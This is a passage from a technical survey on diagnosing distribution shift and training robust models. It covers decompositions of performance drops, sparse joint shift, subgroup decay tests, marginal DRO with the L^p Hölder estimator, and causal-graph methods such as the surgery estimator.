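The decomposition also depends on which covariates it includes. A model without $C$ that predicts 0.30 has an expected squared error of 0.21 before the change and 0.29 after it. If $x$ is the only covariate, the whole rise of 0.08 falls in the changed-label term. Suppose instead that the decomposition also includes $C$, while the model stays the same. The model's expected error is 0.17 when $C = 0$ and 0.33 when $C = 1$. The shared distribution weights these two cases equally, so the expected error under it is 0.25. The harder-covariates and new-covariates terms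 are then 0.04 each, and the changed-label term is zero.

A developer can record $C$ or, without it, use conditional DRO to guard against the shift. The probability of the outcome rises by a factor of 1.67, so conditional DRO needs $\Gamma = 1.67$ to cover the change. The prediction with the lowest worst-case squared error is then 0.50.

| Response | Error before the change | Error after the change |
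|---|---|---|
| Ignore $C$, predict 0.30 | 0.21 | 0.29 |
| Hedge, predict 0.50 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| Record $C$, predict 0.2 or 0.6 | 0.18 | 0.22 |

Hedging loses 0.04 before the change and gains 0.04 after it, while recording $C$ is better in both periods. Some covariate shift remains, because patients with $C = 1$, who are harder to predict, have become three times as common. Marginal DRO with $\alpha = 1/3$ would protect against this shift. But recording $C$ helps only if staff can measure it before the model makes its prediction and in the same way everywhere, and if the risk given $x$ and $C$ stays stable. Hedging makes sense when one of these conditions fails, or when nobody knows what the missing variable is.

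When a neural network learns its own features, those features take the place of $X$, and training can turn one kind of shift into another. Cai and colleagues studied land-use classifiers trained on satellite images from before 2013 and tested on images from 2016 onwards. With ERM, accuracy dropped by about 7 points, and changes in the label given the features accounted for almost none of the drop. They then tried a domain-adversarial network, which learns features that make the two periods hard to tell apart. The two covariate terms together fell from 7.4 points to 1.7, but the term for the label given the features rose from zero to 5.3, and accuracy on the later images was no better.

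### When the new site has no labels

Labels often arrive too late for this kind of comparison. The retailer that Duan and colleagues describe had to wait a year after a customer's first purchase to know whether the customer had left. When it built its model in September 2013, it had no outcomes for anyone who had joined since the October 2012 promotion.

Without new labels, one has to assume something about the shift. Chen, Zaharia and Zou (2022), in *Estimating and Explaining Model Performance When Both Covariates and Labels Shift*, assume that the label and at most $m$ features, $X_1$, may shift together, while $P(X_2 \mid X_1, Y)$ stays fixed. They call this sparse joint shift. Label shift ($m = 0$) and subset shift in at most $m$ features are special cases. Unlike them, sparse joint shift allows the relation between $Y$ and $X_1$ to change.

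We can then use the features that keep their distribution given $X_1$ and $Y$ to estimate the share of each missing label at each value of $X_1$. Suppose that at every age, 80% of infected people and 10% of uninfected people have a fever. If 66% of older people at the new site have a fever, the infected share $r$ among them solves $0.8r + 0.1(1-r) = 0.66$, so $r = 0.8$. If fever were equally common with and without infection, every value of $r$ would fit.

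This calculation assumes that age is the feature that shifted. To identify the shifted features as well, Chen and colleagues require that the labels can be told apart using the remaining features, whichever set of up to $m$ features is suspected of shifting. At each value of the features in the true and suspected sets, the distributions of the remaining features under the different labels must be linearly independent, meaning that no distribution is a weighted sum of the others. This condition fails if more than half of the features may shift, because the true and suspected sets may together contain every feature, leaving none to compare. *Sparse joint shift in multinomial classification* (2023) proves a more general version, in which a matrix built from the class probabilities must have full rank.

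The assumption excludes the unrecorded-variable example above. In that example, the covariates have the same distribution before and after, so any estimate based on them alone would show no change, even though the risk rose from 0.30 to 0.50.

SEES, an algorithm by Chen and colleagues, searches for weights on the training cases that reproduce the covariate distribution at the new site and depend only on the label and a few features. Weighting the training losses by them gives an estimate of accuracy at the new site. In a test on COVID-19 data, they simulated a new variant by raising the share of positive tests from 40% to 80% among older people and to 50% among younger people. The age mix stayed the same while the frequencies of most other features changed, so comparing the features one at a time would have suggested other features rather than age. SEES identified age and estimated an accuracy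 gap of 16.7 points, compared with a true gap of 15.5. A method that assumes label shift estimated 26.3 points, and one that assumes covariate shift estimated 1.6.

That test satisfied the assumption by design. On employment data with real differences between states, the estimated gap was typically off by about 3 points for both versions of SEES and by 5.2 for both alternatives. On insurance data from different years, one version of SEES was off by 1.7 points and the other by 2.2, compared with 2.1 for the label-shift method. The errors tended to grow as more features shifted together with the label.

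### Tracing a drop to variables and subgroups

Once labels are available, Feng, Singh and colleagues (2024), in *A hierarchical decomposition for explaining ML performance discrepancies*, divide each part of a drop among single variables without needing a causal graph. For the changed-label part, let $\Delta(x) = R_Q(x) - R_P(x)$ be the change in conditional risk at $x$. For a set of variables $s$, let $\Delta_s(x)$ be the change that would occur if the new outcome probability depended only on the old one, a few baseline variables such as age and sex, and the variables in $s$. The score of the set is

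$$v(s) = 1 - \frac{\mathbb{E}_Q\big[(\Delta_s(X) - \Delta(X))^2\big]}{\mathbb{E}_Q\big[\Delta(X)^2\big]},$$

which equals 1 if a shift in $s$ alone reproduces the change everywhere. Each variable then gets its Shapley value, the average gain in $v$ from adding it to every possible set of the others.

Feng and colleagues applied a model for predicting hospital readmission, trained on general patients, to patients with heart failure. Accuracy fell from 70% to 53%, mainly because of covariate shift. Nearly every variable had a significantly different mean in the two groups, so comparing means was little help. The Shapley values were high for only two diagnoses, one related to drugs or toxic substances and the other to mental and substance use disorders in remission. This fits what the hospital's clinicians knew, since more than 80% of its heart-failure patients reported current or past substance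 use. The confidence intervals were too wide to show which of the two diagnoses mattered more.

Average accuracy can hide a large drop in one group. *Who experiences large model decay and why?* (Singh, Xia and colleagues, 2025) presents SHIFT, a method that tests whether a model's performance has dropped by more than a chosen tolerance in any subgroup above a chosen size. It tests separately for covariate shift and conditional shift, using part of the data to find a candidate subgroup and the rest to test it. If a test finds such a subgroup, a second round checks whether a shift in a few variables could explain the drop in every subgroup. A variable remains a possible explanation unless the data rule it out, so small samples tend to leave many possible explanations.

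Both groups studied models that predict public health insurance, trained in Nebraska and applied in Louisiana, but they explained the drop in performance differently. Feng and colleagues attributed it mainly to conditional shift, with income as the leading variable. Singh and colleagues, using SHIFT, found both covariate and conditional shift and identified demographics as the source. Part of the disagreement may arise because Feng and colleagues treated age, sex and race as baseline variables, which receive no score, whereas Singh and colleagues tested demographics as one of five groups of variables. Updating the model only for the affected subgroup and the demographic variables gave an AUC of 0.748, compared with 0.730 for retraining on everything, but the confidence intervals overlap considerably.

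In a second case, Singh and colleagues moved a readmission model from an academic hospital to a safety-net hospital, which serves many poor and uninsured patients. Accuracy fell by 6.1 points overall and by 15.4 points in a subgroup containing 42% of patients. The number of emergency-department visits was the leading variable for both kinds of shift, and the two hospitals had extracted it from their records differently. After a correction, the covariate shift no longer caused a significant drop in any subgroup. Robust training would have been the wrong remedy for this part of the problem, because it would have lowered the model's accuracy to guard against a data-processing error.

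### Signs of a wrong diagnosis

When $X$ overlaps little between the two distributions, the changed-label term depends on few cases. Suppose one type of patient makes up 99% of the first hospital's patients and 1% of the second's, and another type makes up the rest. The shared distribution weights the two types equally, so among 1,000 patients from the first hospital, ten carry half the weight. Outside the overlap, the two kinds of shift cannot be separated. In the test with training data up to age 25, the changed-label term was almost exactly zero, but it covered only young people. Any difference in how older people's covariates relate to employment would have gone into the new-covariates term.

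Chen and Xia (2025), in *General and Estimable Learning Bound Unifying Covariate and Concept Shifts*, handle the missing overlap by matching cases that are close but not identical. They use entropic optimal transport, which turns one covariate distribution into the other at the lowest transport cost, with a small penalty that spreads out the matches. The transport cost measures covariate shift, and the average distance between the label distributions of matched cases measures conditional shift. These two measures, the training error, and limits on how steeply the model and the loss can change give an upper bound on deployment error that one can estimate from labelled samples.

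This measure can mislead as a diagnosis, though, because it can be positive when only the covariates shift. Suppose the risk of a disease is 10% at age 40 and 30% at age 70 in every hospital. If one hospital has only 40-year-olds and another only 70-year-olds, every match pairs a 40-year-old with a 70-year-old, and the measured conditional shift is 0.2.

The split also needs enough labels. With 100 labelled cases from Maryland, an accuracy near 61% has a standard error of 4.9 points, so even the total drop of 9 points would not be significant at the 5% level, and splitting it would be pointless. To check that the result is stable, one can repeat the analysis on resampled data, with another site classifier, and with another shared distribution, such as one proportional to the smaller of the two densities. Cai and colleagues found that their conclusions depended little on the choice of shared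 distribution. If the largest term changes from one run to the next, it is safer to let both parts of the distribution move.

### With only one data set

A single data set often records dates, wards or regions, and splitting it by one of these allows the same comparisons on a smaller scale. Chen and colleagues, for example, split census data by state and insurance data by year to form their test pairs. Such splits reveal only the kinds of change already present in the data.

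For other changes, the developer has to sort the variables into the fixed, shifting and dependent groups of Subbaswamy and colleagues by reasoning about how the data arise. In the test-ordering example, the shifted distribution describes a real change of policy only if the fixed variables include enough of the common causes of the test order and its effects. If doctors also order a test because a patient looks ill, and the record doesn't show this, patients with the test are sicker than their records suggest. Reweighting the data towards more tests would then raise the share of sicker patients, which a policy of testing more people would not do.

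The assumption that the distribution of the label given the covariates stays fixed needs the same scrutiny, and a single data set cannot confirm it. A developer can list the known causes of the outcome, remove those already in the data, and ask whether any that remain are likely to differ between sites. If a cause is likely to differ and the developer cannot record it, the uncertainty set should allow $P(Y \mid X)$ to shift.

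## Training against a shift in some of the covariates

If a developer has good reason to think that $P(Y \mid X)$ stays fixed, marginal DRO can protect a model against changes in the covariates alone. Its worst-case loss has a simple formula, but this contains the conditional risk, which is hard to estimate when each covariate value comes with a single label.

### The set of subpopulations and its dual

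Duchi and colleagues define the uncertainty set through mixtures. A covariate distribution $Q_0$ belongs to it if one can write the training distribution of the covariates as

$$P_X = a\,Q_0 + (1-a)\,Q_1$$

for some share $a \ge \alpha$ and some other distribution $Q_1$. The developer doesn't need to know who belongs to $Q_0$.

As before, the likelihood ratio $w = dQ_0/dP_X$ is then at most $1/\alpha$. Conversely, if $w \le 1/\alpha$, then $P_X - \alpha Q_0$ is a nonnegative measure, and rescaling it gives $Q_1$.

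Write $R(x)$ for the conditional risk. Since $w$ averages 1 and never exceeds $1/\alpha$, any threshold $\eta$ satisfies

$$\mathbb{E}[w(X)R(X)] = \eta + \mathbb{E}\big[w(X)(R(X)-\eta)\big] \le \eta + \frac{1}{\alpha}\,\mathbb{E}\big[(R(X)-\eta)_+\big].$$

The two sides are equal if the worst fraction $\alpha$ of the conditional risks lie above $\eta$, and $w$ is $1/\alpha$ where the risk is above $\eta$ and zero where it is below. Minimising the right side over $\eta$ therefore gives the exact worst-case loss, which is the CVaR of the conditional risk.

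For subset shift, we replace $X$ with $X_1$ and $Y$ with the pair $(X_2, Y)$, so the conditional risk becomes $R_1(x_1) = \mathbb{E}[\ell(h(X),Y) \mid X_1 = x_1]$. The model $h$ still predicts from all the covariates, but its losses are averaged over $X_2$ as well as $Y$ before we take the tail. By the Jensen argument that put marginal DRO below joint DRO, this extra averaging cannot raise the worst case at a given $\alpha$.

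If $X_1$ takes only a few values, as with a patient's region or a document's topic in language-model training, $R_1$ is a set of group averages that we can estimate from ordinary data. $R_1$ is harder to estimate when $X_1$ is continuous or includes many covariates.

### Estimating the conditional risk

Suppose every patient in the data has a different record. Then the only available estimate of the average loss at $x_i$ is the single loss $\ell_i$. Putting it into the dual formula gives joint DRO, even though the developer meant to hedge only against covariate shift. A better estimate needs more labels at each $x$ or information from similar cases.

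Where people produce the labels, the developer can ask several of them to label the same input. With $n$ inputs and $m$ labels for each, one averages the $m$ losses at each input and puts the averages into the dual formula. For a fixed model with losses between 0 and $M$, Duchi and colleagues prove that the error is at most of order

$$\frac{M}{\alpha}\left(n^{-1/2} + m^{-1/2}\right).$$

Because of the division by $\alpha$, smaller subpopulations require more data, and collecting more inputs cannot make up for having too few labels on each. With a total of 10,000 labels, the bound is lowest at 100 inputs with 100 labels each. Collecting repeated labels for the same input is impossible when the label is a patient's outcome, which happens only once.

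A second approach rewrites the excess risk in terms of individual losses:

$$\mathbb{E}\big[(R(X)-\eta)_+\big] = \max_{0 \le g \le 1}\ \mathbb{E}\big[g(X)\,(\ell(h(X),Y)-\eta)\big].$$

The best weight function $g$ equals 1 where the conditional risk exceeds $\eta$ and 0 elsewhere. Because $g$ depends only on $X$, it cannot single out the high-loss cases among those with the same covariates. But if all the covariate values in a sample differ, an unrestricted $g$ can single out individual high-loss cases, which makes the method joint DRO again. So one has to limit $g$ to functions that give similar weights to cases with similar covariates.

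Duchi and colleagues try two such limits. The first takes $g$ from a reproducing kernel Hilbert space, a class of functions built from a measure of similarity between inputs, and bounds its norm. The second requires $g$ to be Hölder continuous, so its values at two points differ by at most a constant times a power of the distance between them. Both limits shrink the set of weights, so the estimated worst case can be too low. The Hölder version still covers every subpopulation whose likelihood ratio changes gradually with the covariates, but it may miss one with a sharp boundary.

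### The $L^p$ Hölder estimator

The third approach starts from an upper bound. For any $p > 1$,

$$\mathbb{E}\big[(R(X)-\eta)_+\big] \le \Big(\mathbb{E}\big[(R(X)-\eta)_+^p\big]\Big)^{1/p}.$$

The weights that attain the right side are proportional to $(R(x)-\eta)_+^{p-1}$. At $p=2$ they rise gradually from zero as the conditional risk $R(x)$ passes the threshold $\eta$, whereas the weights for CVaR jump from 0 to 1. If the conditional risk is smooth, the weights at $p=2$ are smooth too, so a search over smooth functions can find them.

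Duchi and colleagues turn this search into a minimisation. At $p=2$, the value they use on real data, it is

$$\min_{h,\,\eta,\,B \ge 0}\ \eta + \frac{1}{\alpha}\max\left\{\epsilon,\ \sqrt{\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i}\Big(\ell_i - \frac{1}{n}\sum_{j}(B_{ij}-B_{ji}) - \eta\Big)_+^2} \;+\; \frac{L}{\epsilon n^2}\sum_{i,j}\|X_i-X_j\|\,B_{ij}\right\}.$$

The variable $B_{ij}$ is the amount of loss moved from case $i$ to case $j$, at a cost proportional to the distance between their covariates. Moving loss doesn't change the total. A high loss surrounded by low ones is probably noise, and spreading it among its neighbours is cheap. When a whole region has high losses, they would have to travel far, so they stay and count towards the worst case. (For other values of $p$, the square and the root become a $p$-th power and a $p$-th root, and $L$ and the distance are raised to the power $p-1$. The printed formula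 has a further factor of $p-1$ in front of the mean, which appears to be a slip in the derivation and makes no difference at $p=2$.)

An example with two cases shows the effect. Their losses are 0 and 2, and the threshold is fixed at 0. If no loss is moved, the root mean square is 1.41. If the two cases have identical covariates, half of the larger loss can be moved without penalty, which leaves each case with a loss of 1 and lowers the result to 1, the average loss. As the distance between their covariates grows, the best amount to move shrinks. Once the distance times $L/\epsilon$ exceeds 1.41, moving any loss adds more in penalty than it takes off the root mean square, so the result stays at 1.41.

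The constant $L$ limits how fast the loss and the conditional risk may change with the covariates. The floor $\epsilon$ prevents the weights from becoming arbitrarily steep when the excess risk is tiny. In practice, Duchi and colleagues tune the ratio $L/\epsilon$ as one number. This ratio limits how much the weights of two cases can differ per unit of distance, when the weights have a root mean square of at most 1.

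At $L = 0$, moving loss between cases carries no penalty, so every case ends up with the average loss. If that average is above $\epsilon$, it is the best threshold, and the objective reduces to ERM apart from a constant due to $\epsilon$. As $L \to \infty$, the penalty prevents any loss from moving between different covariate values. If no two cases have identical covariates, then $B = 0$ and the objective becomes the $p=2$ form of joint DRO. Loss can still move between cases with identical covariates, because the distance between them is zero, so for subset shift in a variable such as region, a very large $L$ gives worst-case training over regional averages.

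Training proceeds as follows:

1. Choose $X_1$ and put its variables on comparable scales, because the distances depend on the units.
2. Choose $\alpha$, set $p = 2$ and list several values of $L/\epsilon$.
3. For each value, minimise the objective over the model, $\eta$ and $B$ by gradient or subgradient descent.
4. Keep the model with the lowest worst-case loss on held-out data.

If the loss is convex in the model's parameters, the whole problem is convex. *Distributionally Robust Losses Against Mixture Covariate Shifts*, an earlier draft of the same work by Duchi, Hashimoto and Namkoong, notes that standard solvers can handle $p=2$ as a second-order cone problem. But $B$ has $n^2$ entries, which is 4 million for 2,000 cases. The fourth step is also difficult without repeated labels, because computing the held-out worst case requires the same unknown conditional risk.

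The choice of $p$ also affects which groups are protected. At the population level, the $p=2$ objective covers every covariate distribution for which the root mean square of the likelihood ratio is at most $1/\alpha$. For a subpopulation with share $s$, this root mean square is $1/\sqrt{s}$, so the objective covers subpopulations with shares as small as $\alpha^2$. Training at $\alpha = 0.3$ protects groups down to 9% of the population, and training at 0.15 protects groups down to about 2%.

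### How much data it takes

For $d$ covariates and $p$ between 1 and 2, Duchi and colleagues compare the trained model's worst-case loss with the lowest achievable value of the $L^p$ bound. With high probability, the first exceeds the second by at most order

$$n^{-(p-1)/(d+1)},$$

plus a term that depends on $\epsilon$. A value of $p$ near 1 brings the bound closer to the true worst case but makes this rate slower. At $p=2$, halving the error takes 8 times as much data with two covariates, about 2,000 times with 10, and more than $10^{15}$ times with 50. Even these figures hold only for a fixed $\epsilon$, which leaves an error of $\epsilon/\alpha$ however large the sample. Shrinking $\epsilon$ removes that error but inflates the constant in front of the rate.

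The guarantee is much better against underestimates. The estimate can fall below the true value of the $L^p$ bound by only about $n^{-1/4}$, whatever the number of covariates. In high dimensions, the estimate is therefore more likely to be too pessimistic than too optimistic. Duchi and colleagues conjecture that this is why the method does better in experiments than the slow rate suggests.

Limiting the shift to a few covariates should make estimation easier, because more cases are then close enough to be pooled. Among 1,000 cases spread evenly between 0 and 1 on a single covariate, about 100 lie within 0.05 of a typical case. With ten such covariates, the expected number within 0.05 on all of them is about one ten-millionth.

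The theorem doesn't show this gain. Its proof compares the sample with the population over $X$ and $Y$ together, which gives the $d+1$ in the exponent, and moving $X_2$ from the covariates to the outcome doesn't change that total. A proof that used the fact that the weights depend only on $X_1$ should give a better bound. For a fixed model and a single shifting covariate, standard results on smooth functions give an error of order $n^{-1/2}$ at $p=2$.

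### A noisy majority and a quiet minority

Duchi and colleagues illustrate the method with a regression in which the covariate $X$ is uniform between −1 and 0 for a minority of 15% of cases and uniform between 0 and 1 for the other 85%. The outcome is $|X|$ in the minority and $|X|$ plus standard normal noise in the majority. The model is a line through the origin, $\theta X$, with absolute error as the loss. No single line fits both groups, because the best slope is −1 for the minority and 1 for the majority.

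The minority's average loss is $(1+\theta)/2$, and the majority's is $\mathbb{E}|(1-\theta)U + \varepsilon|$, where $U$ is uniform between 0 and 1 and $\varepsilon$ is the noise. At $\theta = 0$, direct calculation gives a loss of 0.50 for the minority and 0.92 for the majority. The two losses are equal, at about 0.82, when $\theta$ is about 0.63, and the average loss over both groups is lowest when $\theta$ is about 0.66. These values don't support the statements by Duchi and colleagues that a slope near 0 performs most evenly, with similar losses in the two groups, and that ERM chooses a slope of 1.

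| Slope | Minority loss | Majority loss | Average loss | Worst 15% by covariate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 | 0.92 | 0.86 | 1.11 |
| 0.38 (marginal DRO) | 0.69 | 0.85 | 0.82 | 1.00 |
| 0.66 (ERM) | 0.83 | 0.81 | 0.82 | 1.04 |
| 0.73 (joint DRO) | 0.86 | 0.81 | 0.82 | 1.06 |
| 1 | 1.00 | 0.80 | 0.83 | 1.16 |

The methods still differ after the correction, though by less than the original description suggests. Marginal DRO with CVaR at $\alpha = 0.15$ fits a flatter line than ERM and barely raises the average loss. Joint DRO fits a steeper line than ERM, which leaves the minority slightly worse off. At that steeper slope, about 84% of the worst individual losses belong to the majority, mostly because of noise that no line could predict. At a slope of 1, joint DRO would put the worst-case loss at 1.89, compared with a true value of 1.16 under covariate shift.

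Marginal DRO doesn't single out the minority, either. At a slope of 0.38, minority cases make up only about a third of the worst 15% by covariate. The rest are majority cases with $X$ near 1, where the flatter line predicts too low.

### Simulations

Duchi and colleagues added irrelevant covariates to this regression and compared the three classes of weights. With 5,000 cases and between 2 and 50 covariates, the kernel class's loss rose the least as covariates were added, but the two Hölder classes had lower losses overall. With one covariate, the kernel class did badly even in large samples, while both Hölder classes came close to the best possible loss.

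The Hölder classes performed differently when the developer chose the wrong $\alpha$. After training at $\alpha = 0.15$ and testing on the worst 5% of the population, only the $L^p$ version gave reasonable results. Its larger uncertainty set can explain this, since at $p=2$ it covers groups as small as about 2% of the population.

In a second set of simulations, they trained at $\alpha = 0.3$ and again tested on the worst 5%. With 1 or 10 covariates, marginal DRO was substantially better than ERM and joint DRO with about 500 or more cases. With 50 covariates, it converged more slowly. It did worse than joint DRO only in the smallest samples, of about 100 cases, and did better than both alternatives above 1,000 cases. Setting $p=2$ worked better than setting $p$ closer to 1.

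The true minority share was 15%, so training at 0.3 overstated it by a factor of two. The loss of marginal DRO still stayed within 1.2 times that of an oracle, a model fitted with knowledge of the two groups, at every group size tested. Marginal DRO also beat joint DRO over several orders of magnitude of $L/\epsilon$. The test conditions were favourable in that Duchi and colleagues chose $L/\epsilon$ using 1,000 held-out inputs with 100 labels each, which few developers have. A separate simulation tests an extension that allows an unrecorded variable to change the conditional risk by up to $\delta$.

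### Word similarity and wine

The first real data set, WS353, contains pairs of words, each rated for similarity from 0 to 10 by 13 people. Duchi and colleagues trained on 1,989 individual ratings, which covered 153 pairs. They represented each pair by the difference between its two standard word vectors and predicted the rating with a quadratic function. All the DRO methods used $\alpha = 0.3$. In the test, they measured each model's error against the pairs' average ratings, on the worst 1% of pairs and on larger fractions up to 100%.

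All the methods had a low average error. On the worst 5% or so of pairs, ERM was close to random guessing. Joint DRO cut that error by nearly half, and marginal DRO cut it further. The data suit marginal DRO because ratings of the same pair have identical covariates, so the estimator can average them without penalty.

For the second, they trained a linear model to predict the quality of 1,500 red wines from chemical measurements and tested it on white wines. White wines are not a subpopulation of red wines, and the relation between chemistry and quality may differ between them, so the guarantee doesn't apply. Marginal DRO with $\alpha = 0.15$ still had a lower loss than ERM and joint DRO, both on all white wines and on the worst fractions of them, for values of $L/\epsilon$ from 0.1 to 300. There were no repeated labels, so the test averaged the highest individual losses. Joint DRO minimises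 the same criterion in training, but here it did so on red wines.

### Predicting reoffending

The COMPAS data record whether people convicted of a crime later committed another. Duchi and colleagues trained linear classifiers with the logistic loss, setting $\alpha = 0.4$ for every DRO method, and averaged results over 100 random splits into 70% training and 30% test data. They used each of seven yes-or-no variables to divide the test set into two groups, and scored each method by its error rate on the worse group. The table's ERM column gives this error rate in percent, and the other columns give the change from ERM's error rate in percentage points.

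| Variable | ERM | Joint, $p=2$ | Joint, $p=1$ | Marginal, $L=0.01$ | Marginal, $L=0.001$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Old | 37.7 | +10.0 | +5.8 | −0.7 | −1.1 |
| Young | 44.6 | +4.0 | +1.2 | +1.4 | +0.4 |
| Black | 37.7 | +9.7 | +5.2 | −1.0 | −1.4 |
| Hispanic | 37.5 | +9.6 | +7.4 | −1.7 | −2.1 |
| Other race | 37.9 | +10.9 | +6.6 | −2.4 | −2.6 |
| Female | 37.5 | +9.2 | +5.9 | −1.5 | −1.9 |
| Misdemeanour | 37.6 | +9.0 | +5.1 | −1.5 | −1.8 |

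Compared with ERM, joint DRO raised the error on all seven variables, by 1 to 11 points, while marginal DRO lowered it on six of them, by roughly 1 to 3 points. The exception is the split between young people and everyone else, where ERM's error was highest. The accompanying text reports the largest improvement, 3%, for young against old. However, the figures show the largest improvement for "other race" and a small rise in error for the young. That rise is within the margin of error at $L=0.001$ but not at $L=0.01$.

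The sentence may be left over from tests with other values of $L$. In their earlier draft, Duchi and colleagues report that $L = 10$ lowered the error for the young by 2.2 points and changed the other six errors by a point or less. At $L = 50$ those six errors rose by 3 to 4 points, and at $L = 100$ marginal DRO was almost as bad as joint DRO. So too large an $L$ can raise the errors here far more than a good one lowers them.

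The gains at small $L$ are also hard to interpret. The improvement over ERM grew slightly as $L$ fell from 0.01 to 0.001, though it should shrink, since $L=0$ is ERM. Duchi and colleagues don't explain this. Some of the improvement may come from how the optimiser reached its solution rather than from protection against covariate shift.

### Restricting the shift with a causal graph

In the COMPAS test, every covariate could shift. Singh and colleagues use a graph to choose the few covariates that may shift, and they intersect a divergence ball with a causal set. Where their assumptions hold, training against this intersection is marginal DRO with shifts only in the chosen covariates, and they fit it with the same $L^p$ estimator.

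They tested it on simulated data with one covariate that causes the outcome and one that the outcome causes. Only the distribution of the cause shifted. In training, most cases had a positive value of the cause and noisy outcomes, while a minority had a negative value. The minority's share of the test data then rose from 20% to 90%. All the models were linear, although the true relation was quadratic.

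ERM was best when the shift was small, but its error grew with the shift. Among the robust methods, joint DRO had the highest error, followed by marginal DRO over both covariates and then marginal DRO over the cause alone, which did well at both small and large shifts. This ordering supports restricting the uncertainty set, but Singh and colleagues tuned each method separately on each test population, which a developer could not do.

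They also fitted a purely causal model, which predicts from the cause alone. In theory it withstands any shift in the cause if it can represent the true relation. Here the model was a straight line and could not represent the curve. Its error was higher than that of the other methods and rose with the minority's share.

The same sets can help evaluate a decision policy before anyone uses it. Singh and colleagues used data on 5,528 patients who received warfarin, a blood thinner whose dose varies between people, to estimate how often a dosing policy would be right in a population with a different racial mix. They reweighted the data to match the new policy's doses, then took the worst subpopulation by covariates. Their estimate was closer to the truth than one that ignored the population shift. Joint DRO was much too pessimistic, with a mean squared error of about 0.7, while the scale of their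 chart stopped below 0.1.

In a simulator of sepsis treatment, discharge from intensive care counts as +1 and death as −1. The ordinary estimate of a policy's value was −0.04. It fell to −0.94, close to certain death, when every part of the patient's state could evolve differently, and to −0.66 when only glucose levels could. The restricted set is therefore less pessimistic, but these estimates were not compared with the policy's actual value under a shift. In a simpler simulation of treatment choice, joint DRO was more accurate for large shifts, because the restricted set at the chosen $\alpha$ was too small to contain them.

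### Choosing features when each user will retrain

Marginal DRO produces a single model for all deployments. Some developers instead ship a device whose users will retrain the model on site. These developers must choose the sensors in advance, because users can retrain only with the sensors the device has. A humidity sensor, for example, might be useless where the developer collected the data but essential in the tropics.

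*Safe Distributionally Robust Feature Selection under Covariate Shift* (Hanada, Akahane and colleagues, 2026) looks for the features that a model could need in at least one deployment. It represents a shift by weights $w_i$ on the $n$ training cases. Each weight lies between $1-\delta$ and $1+\delta$, and the weights sum to $n$. Each user fits a linear model with an $L_1$ penalty, which adds $\lambda$ times the sum of the absolute coefficients to the loss and sets many coefficients to exactly zero. The developer should keep every feature that has a nonzero coefficient under at least one allowed set of weights.

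There are infinitely many such sets, so the method works by ruling features out. A feature's coefficient is zero if

$$\Big|\sum_i w_i\, r_i\, x_{ij}\Big| < \lambda,$$

where $x_{ij}$ is the value of feature $j$ in case $i$ and $r_i$ is the slope of the loss at the fitted prediction. For squared loss, $r_i$ is proportional to the prediction error. The feature is then too weakly related to the remaining errors to justify its penalty.

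The errors $r_i$ depend on the weights, and nobody can refit the model for every allowed set of weights. Hanada and colleagues use the model trained on the original data to show that the unknown errors lie in a ball of known radius. From this they derive an upper limit on the left side that holds for every allowed set of weights. If this limit is below $\lambda$, no user within the range could need the feature. Checking all $d$ features takes time of order $dn\log n$. The limit is conservative, so the method may keep unnecessary features but never discards a necessary one. An earlier method by Swaroop and co-authors (2025) optimises an approximate objective and lacks this guarantee.

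Hanada and colleagues applied the method to 16 data sets and measured the share of features it removed. That share fell as the allowed shift grew and as the penalty weakened. They did not measure prediction error, because removing a feature with a zero coefficient cannot change the fitted model.

The shifts in these tests were very small. The largest allowed the weights to change by a total of about 1 across the data set, so $\delta$ was about $1/n$. In the smallest data set, with 62 cases, a case could gain or lose about 1.6% of its weight, and in the largest, with 52,397 cases, about 0.002%. Marginal DRO at $\alpha = 0.3$ allows some cases to count more than three times as much and others not at all. No one has tested whether the method can still remove many features under shifts that large.

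## Training when a feature's tie to the label changes

Marginal DRO assumes that $P(Y \mid X)$ stays fixed when the covariates shift. This assumption fails if a shifting feature is an effect of the label or shares an unrecorded cause with it. A change in how that feature arises then changes $P(Y \mid X)$, even if every other mechanism stays the same.

### A stable feature and an unstable one

Suppose a label is equally likely to be positive or negative. A stable feature $S$ agrees with the label in 75% of cases everywhere. An unstable feature $U$ agrees with it in 90% of cases in training and 30% in deployment. The two features are independent given the label. In a bird classifier, $S$ might describe the bird and $U$ the background of the photograph.

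With these numbers, ERM follows $U$ whenever the features disagree. It is 90% accurate in training and 30% accurate in deployment, whereas a model that uses only $S$ is 75% accurate in both.

| | Share of cases, training | Share of cases, deployment | $U$ is right, training | $U$ is right, deployment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $S$ and $U$ agree | 70% | 40% | 96% | 56% |
| $S$ and $U$ disagree | 30% | 60% | 75% | 12.5% |

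Reweighting the training data to match the deployment covariates would double the weight of the cases in which the features disagree. But $U$ is still right in three quarters of those training cases, so the reweighted model also follows $U$. Its estimated deployment accuracy would be 84%, but its real accuracy would be 30%. Marginal DRO has the same problem because it also changes only the weights of the training cases, not their labels.

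An uncertainty set that fits this shift fixes the joint distribution of $S$ and $Y$ and lets $U$ shift given both. Cases in which $U$ disagrees with the label become seven times as common, so the set needs $\alpha = 1/7$. Over this set, a model that follows $U$ has a worst-case accuracy of 30% and a model that follows $S$ has 75%, so DRO selects the model that follows $S$. To build such a set, a developer has to know which features are unstable, which can be learned from a causal graph, several training environments, judgements about data quality, or pairs of examples that differ only in irrelevant ways.

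### Removing a mechanism with a causal graph

Subbaswamy, Schulam and Saria (2018), in *Preventing Failures Due to Dataset Shift*, use a graph to remove the unstable mechanism from the prediction. In their example, a hospital diagnoses lung cancer $T$ from chest pain $C$ and aspirin use $A$. Cancer causes chest pain, which aspirin relieves. Smoking, which the data don't record, raises the risk of cancer and leads doctors to prescribe aspirin. Prescribing habits differ between hospitals, while the other mechanisms stay the same.

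Dropping aspirin from the covariates isn't enough, because chest pain depends on aspirin use and so its relation to cancer also varies with prescribing habits. The only stable subset of the features is the empty one, so a model restricted to stable subsets predicts the overall frequency of cancer for everyone.

The surgery estimator instead predicts as if something unrelated to smoking had determined who takes aspirin. In causal notation, $do(A)$ stands for setting aspirin use from outside, and the estimator is

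$$P(T \mid C, do(A)) \propto P(T)\,P(C \mid T, A).$$

Neither factor on the right depends on prescribing habits, and a developer can estimate both from ordinary data. Suppose, with invented numbers, that half of all patients smoke, and that 20% of smokers and 4% of non-smokers have cancer. Among aspirin users, 60% of those with cancer and 10% of those without it have chest pain. If 80% of smokers and 20% of non-smokers at one hospital take aspirin, an aspirin user with chest pain there has a 55% chance of cancer. At a hospital where those aspirin rates are reversed, the chance is 32%. The surgery estimate is 45% at both hospitals, which is too low for the first and too high for the second, but it doesn't change with prescribing habits.

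For a general graph, the method works as follows:

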